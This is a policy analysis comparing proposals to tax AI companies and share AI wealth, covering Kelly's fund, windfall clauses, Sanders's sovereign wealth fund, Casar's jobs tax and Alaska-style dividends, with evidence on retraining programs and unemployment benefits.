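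In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down Maryland's rule against listing its advertising tax as a separate charge on customers' bills (Accounting Today, *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*). Even under that rule, companies could have raised their basic prices to cover the tax, and they could do the same under Kelly's plan. His tax would, however, avoid one of the legal challenges to state taxes. NetChoice is suing Illinois over its tax on targeted ads partly under the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act (MediaPost, *NetChoice Sues To Strike Illinois Tax On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms*, 2026). That law restricts state and local taxes, not federal ones.

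Reason pointed to the Universal Service Fund as a precedent for a levy on one industry. Phone companies pay into the fund to subsidize service in rural and poor areas, and they usually recover the money through a charge on customers' bills. The levy rose from about 6 percent of the revenue it applies to in 2000 to more than 30 percent in recent years, as people spent less on the long-distance calls it covers. The base of Kelly's usage tax could also shrink if AI companies delivered the same service in fewer kilobytes.

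AI developers would probably pass on part of the usage tax too. Gordon and Patel expect the costs of a token tax to spread across the economy, because businesses use AI to make other products. This would partly serve Kelly's purposes, since an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay something toward their benefits. But a hospital using AI to read scans faster would also pay.

The excess-profits tax is the hardest to pass on. If a company has already set its prices to earn as much as it can, a tax on part of its profit gives it no reason to change them. But this tax might raise little from AI developers for years. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.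 Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares, so the operating loss is a better guide to whether the business makes money.

An excess-profits tax would have collected nothing from Anthropic that quarter. Amodei's 3 percent tax, applied to all of its revenue, would have collected $510 million and nearly doubled the operating loss. The company made an operating profit the previous quarter, so it may be close to lasting profitability. Even then, it could owe little for some time unless Kelly's bill limits deductions. Federal law lets companies use past losses to reduce later taxable income, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

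### Would the spending help?

Federal retraining has a poor reputation. Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* quotes Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC, who described the government's record on large programs as "none of it very good". Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress replies that the programs have had too little money, because the United States spends a fifth as much on workforce programs as other advanced economies do on average. The evidence suggests that program design matters as much as money.

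The research firm Mathematica and its partners published the main evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2012. They compared participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and followed both groups for four years. Participants worked much less in the first two years, when many were in training. By the fourth year they worked about as much as the comparison group but earned about $3,300 a year less. Because workers chose whether to enroll, the participants may have had worse prospects in ways the study did not measure.

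In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman found a way around that problem. The Labor Department decided whether groups of laid-off workers qualified for the program, and some of its investigators approved far more petitions than others. Groups were assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers who qualified with similar workers who did not. Over ten years, those who qualified earned about $50,000 more in total, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

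Hyman's method is more convincing about cause and effect, and his longer follow-up allowed more time for the benefits of training to appear. But his result is most informative about borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered, and it cannot separate the effect of training from that of the income support that came with it. Most workers in both studies had lost manufacturing jobs. A laid-off graphic designer may have more education and live in a city with more employers, which should help, but AI may change the occupation she is training for before she finishes.

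Sector-based training has the best results. Providers work with employers in one industry, screen applicants and prepare them for specific jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that the programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent after training. Places were assigned at random, so differences in motivation cannot explain the gains.

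These trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers, many of them young, who had passed the screening. Raising someone's pay from $20,000 a year to $25,000 is a success, but it does not show that a program could restore the income of an office worker who used to earn $70,000. Some successful programs trained people for entry-level computer support, a field that AI may now shrink.

Ordinary training grants have done less well. In a randomized trial that began in 2011, Mathematica studied the main federal job programs and found that access to training money had little effect on earnings over 30 months, while one-on-one help from staff raised earnings. If Kelly's council could choose which programs to fund, these results would be a reason to favor providers that work with employers already committed to hiring over a general expansion of course funding.

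The effects of higher unemployment benefits are easier to predict, since people with higher benefits generally stay out of work longer. In an influential 1990 study of American claimants, Bruce Meyer estimated that raising the wage replacement rate by 10 percentage points added about a week and a half to the average spell of unemployment. If that estimate held for a larger change, raising the rate from 50 to 75 percent would add nearly four weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would then draw up to $3,000 in benefits for those extra weeks, in addition to the higher payments in earlier weeks.

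Longer unemployment isn't always wasteful. Raj Chetty found in 2008 that about 60 percent of the increase in time unemployed caused by benefits came from people who could now afford to keep looking, rather than from a weaker incentive to work. The incentive can also matter less in a crisis. Peter Ganong and colleagues found that the extra $600 a week that Congress paid in 2020 slowed job-finding only slightly, even though most recipients got more than their old wage. But the pandemic was unusual because many jobs were unavailable and people knew the payments were temporary.

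Higher benefits are most reliable at preventing hardship. Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that each 10-percentage-point increase in wage replacement reduced the drop in a family's food spending after a job loss by almost 3 percentage points. This would probably hold for AI-displaced workers too, because families need food regardless of what caused the layoff. It is less certain that 26 weeks of benefits would be enough. Goldman's research suggests that AI layoffs hit workers 35 and older hardest and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). A worker whose whole occupation is shrinking could run out of benefits before finding a job that pays nearly as well.

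## Windfall clauses, public ownership and AI dividends compared

Kelly's fund is one of several proposals for sharing the money made from AI. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any enormous future profits. Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half the shares of AI companies, and Representative Greg Casar would tax AI to pay for jobs. An AI dividend would send everyone a regular payment, as Alaska does with its oil money. The proposals differ most in how soon the money would arrive and how much of it would reach a person who has lost a job.

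### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if these ever became huge relative to the world economy. No company would have to sign, but a company that did would be under contract. The suggested rates work like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
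|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion, somewhat less than it is today, and a company's profit is 2 percent of that, or $2 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. In total it would owe $209 billion, or 10.45 percent of its profit. At the ordinary US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, if paid in full, it would owe about twice as much. At a more familiar profit of $150 billion, a company would owe only $500 million under the clause.

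A company might sign a windfall clause because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a developer with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. They estimated that its promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At a 20 percent chance, the same calculation gives $13 billion. The best time to get signatures is therefore before anyone knows which company will win, and that time may be running out for the leading developers.

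A windfall clause could also pay people outside the United States, such as a call center worker in Manila who lost her job to an American AI system. She would get nothing from Kelly's fund. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they defend the clause partly because it requires persuading individual companies rather than a political majority.

Enforcement is the main weakness of windfall clauses. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, considers a developer that breaks its promise by selling its most promising technology to a company that never signed the clause. An English court would normally award damages based on the chance of a windfall, and nothing if it considered that chance "remote speculation". If keeping the promise would cost the developer 10 percent of its future profits, breaking it would cost at most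 about the same, plus legal fees, and only if the developer lost in court.

Bridge suggested several fixes, though he thought none was foolproof. The contract could let a panel of experts value the loss instead of leaving that to a skeptical judge. The recipient could give something in return for the promise, because English courts will not order a company to carry out a promise that is purely a gift. The company could also promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares. The problem is smaller if a company has already earned the windfall and refuses to pay, because its accounts would show roughly what it owes.

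In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits could rationally spend trillions looking for a loophole, while the clause's drafters might have had $10 million. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns because the number of possible arguments is limited. Companies would look for loopholes in a tax too, but Congress can amend a tax the next year, while the recipient of a windfall cannot change the contract alone.

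No major AI company had adopted a windfall clause by early 2025, when the forecasting site Metaculus resolved AABoyles's 2020 question, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, and none appears to have adopted one since. The closest precedent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, is OpenAI's cap on the profits its commercial arm could distribute. OpenAI has given up the cap, and its foundation now plans to spend income from the company on philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment.

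### Sanders's plan for public ownership

A company's shares can be valuable before it earns any profit, and Sanders would use this to reach developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic early. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would impose a tax on a company once its yearly AI sales passed $200 million. AI sales would include data centers, computing equipment, large AI models and advanced robotics.

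The company would pay by issuing enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a founder who owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so Amazon would have to separate its AI data centers from its online store.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that issued shares later would have to give the fund an equal number. If investors put $10 billion into a developer, the public's half of the company would gain about $5 billion in value at the private owners' expense. Raising money would become much more expensive for developers that still need outside investment.

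A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would pick its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit.

In the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could distribute 5 percent of its value each year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. Payments of that size would leave none of the distribution for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also mentions.

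The payment is uncertain because the act only authorizes Congress to appropriate the 5 percent, and Congress would still have to vote for the money. It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Company dividends are the most obvious source, since distributions cannot require the fund to sell shares. The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. Developers that lose money could contribute very little of this.

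Sanders also claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, so they would have no investment to lose. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value. If share prices dropped by 40 percent, the yearly payment would fall to about $610.

The argument for public ownership starts from the same premise as Kelly's 2026 speech. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writes that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth should benefit everyone. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) adds that voting shares would let the government steer companies directly, which a cash tax cannot do.

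The idea has support well beyond the left. Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in 10 Americans surveyed in June 2026 favored making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. According to Osmonbekov, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake, though a stake could be much smaller than half. Members of the Trump administration were already discussing more modest versions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

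Courts might strike down Sanders's tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, which is impractical for a tax on companies concentrated in a few states. It also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from the population rule. But a company with $300 million of AI sales would give up half its shares, just as one with $300 billion would, so a court could decide that the tax is on ownership rather than activity.

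LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends payment in stock by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case is good evidence that a government can accept something other than money, but weaker evidence that it can take half of a company, because Maryland's tax was only a tenth of the shells.

The first economic objection is to the threshold. A company with $201 million in AI sales would lose half its shares, while one with $199 million would owe nothing. Some companies would stay small on purpose or sell themselves before they reached the threshold. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the tax would probably reach well beyond the industry's leaders. A surprise tax on existing wealth cannot discourage investments already made, but this tax would also apply to every future company that grew large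 enough, and founders would plan for it.

Public ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. If every household expected a check from AI companies, a safety rule that cut their profits would cost voters money. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's goals but objects that ownership ties the public interest to corporate profits. The Hoover Institution worries more about politicians using the shares for their own purposes. It says Canada's national pension fund limits this risk through an independent board that appoints managers and sets investment policy. Sanders's commissioners would have some protection, because the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But Sanders wants them to pursue social goals as well as returns, which makes it harder to tell good management from political interference.

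### Casar's tax to create jobs

Casar's proposal is the closest to Kelly's. His *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in August, would tax large AI companies every year, starting at 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, elder care and building homes. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to PolicyRisk. If each job cost $75,000 a year, $3 billion would pay for 40,000 of them. That would offset less than four months of AI job losses at the rate Goldman estimated for June.

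Casar's tax rates would rise if unemployment passed 5 percent, counting people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. Higher rates would help protect the program's income in a recession, when the income of Kelly's fund would probably fall. However, AI companies would also pay more if a banking crisis unrelated to AI pushed unemployment above 5 percent.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because their developer may not sell access to them. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company running such a model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to work out why a company had cut its staff, and a similar problem held back Trade Adjustment Assistance.

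### AI dividends and the Alaska precedent

An AI dividend is a way of spending money, so almost any tax on AI could finance one. The working precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 the state has made equal yearly payments to nearly every resident, including children. Each person received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Because the amount varies so much, the payment is useful as a supplement to wages but poorly suited to replacing them.

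Alaska's experience also suggests that a large fund does not guarantee a large dividend. Its fund holds about $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 per resident. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per resident, yet he expects it to pay about as much as Alaska did in 2025. Alaska could afford to pay more, but its legislature spends most of the money it draws from the fund on state services, and Congress would be tempted to do the same.

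The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend led people to stop working, a common worry about giving people free money. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no change in the share of Alaskans with jobs, but the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less, but residents also had more to spend at local businesses, which could then hire more staff.

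This is reassuring about a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year, but it is weak evidence about a payment large enough to live on. Alaska's oil money also comes largely from out-of-state buyers, so the dividend adds to what Alaskans can spend. But a national AI dividend would come mostly from American companies and their shareholders and customers, whose spending might fall.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) points out that oil and gas revenue built both the Alaskan fund and the Norwegian one that Sanders admires. Alaska owned the land the oil came from, so it could charge for the oil without taking anyone's company. The nearest equivalent in AI is the writing and other work used to train the models, but that belongs to millions of people.

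### How the designs compare

| | Kelly's fund | Windfall clause | Sanders's act | Casar's bill | AI dividend on Alaska's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary to sign, then binding | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory if taxes finance it |
| What companies pay on | Digital advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits | Profits above 0.1 percent of world output | Their stock, once AI sales pass $200 million | Token value or AI revenue | Depends on the tax; oil revenue in Alaska |
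| When money arrives | Early, through a $30 billion Treasury advance | After a windfall, possibly never | Shares within months, cash later | Probably a year or more after enactment | After savings build up; six years in Alaska |
| Who receives it | Mainly workers, also small businesses | Undecided, possibly people worldwide | Everyone, through payments or services | People hired with grants, some trainees | Every resident |
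| Who controls it | A council, under rules set by Congress | Whoever the contract names | Seven commissioners; Congress controls spending | The Labor Department | Trustees invest; legislators set the payment |
| If AI profits stay low | Advertising and usage taxes still bring in money | Pays nothing | Shares lose value and pay few dividends | Still collects tax on sales | Small payments, unless other taxes finance it |

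The amount each person gets depends heavily on whether the money goes to everyone or only to displaced workers. Kelly's $30 billion advance would come to about $88 each if divided among all US residents, or $30,000 each if divided among one million displaced workers. Sanders's fund is much larger, but it would pay a laid-off worker who lives alone only about $1,020 a year. Kelly's higher unemployment benefits would give the Arizona worker who earned $1,000 a week an extra $11,180 over 26 weeks.

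Kelly's fund therefore does better if job losses are moderate and start soon, while AI developers are still earning little or no profit. If people cannot find work after their benefits run out, Casar's program would be more useful because it creates jobs directly, which matters more than training when few employers are hiring.

A dividend would reach freelancers, new graduates and others whom unemployment insurance misses. It also makes more sense if AI holds down pay across most occupations, since officials could not then tell whom AI had harmed. But a dividend large enough to live on would be extremely expensive. Paying every resident $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would need about $82 trillion to cover that, nearly 12 times the size of the fund Sanders proposes.

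The case for public ownership is strongest if AI companies become far more valuable while reporting little taxable profit. The public would already own half of that value, although it could spend it only by collecting dividends or selling shares. A windfall clause is most useful if one company captures several percent of the world's output and people in other countries lose work as a result. Companies could sign one now, whatever Congress decides about the other policies. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest reducing what a company owes under the clause if its taxes become very high.
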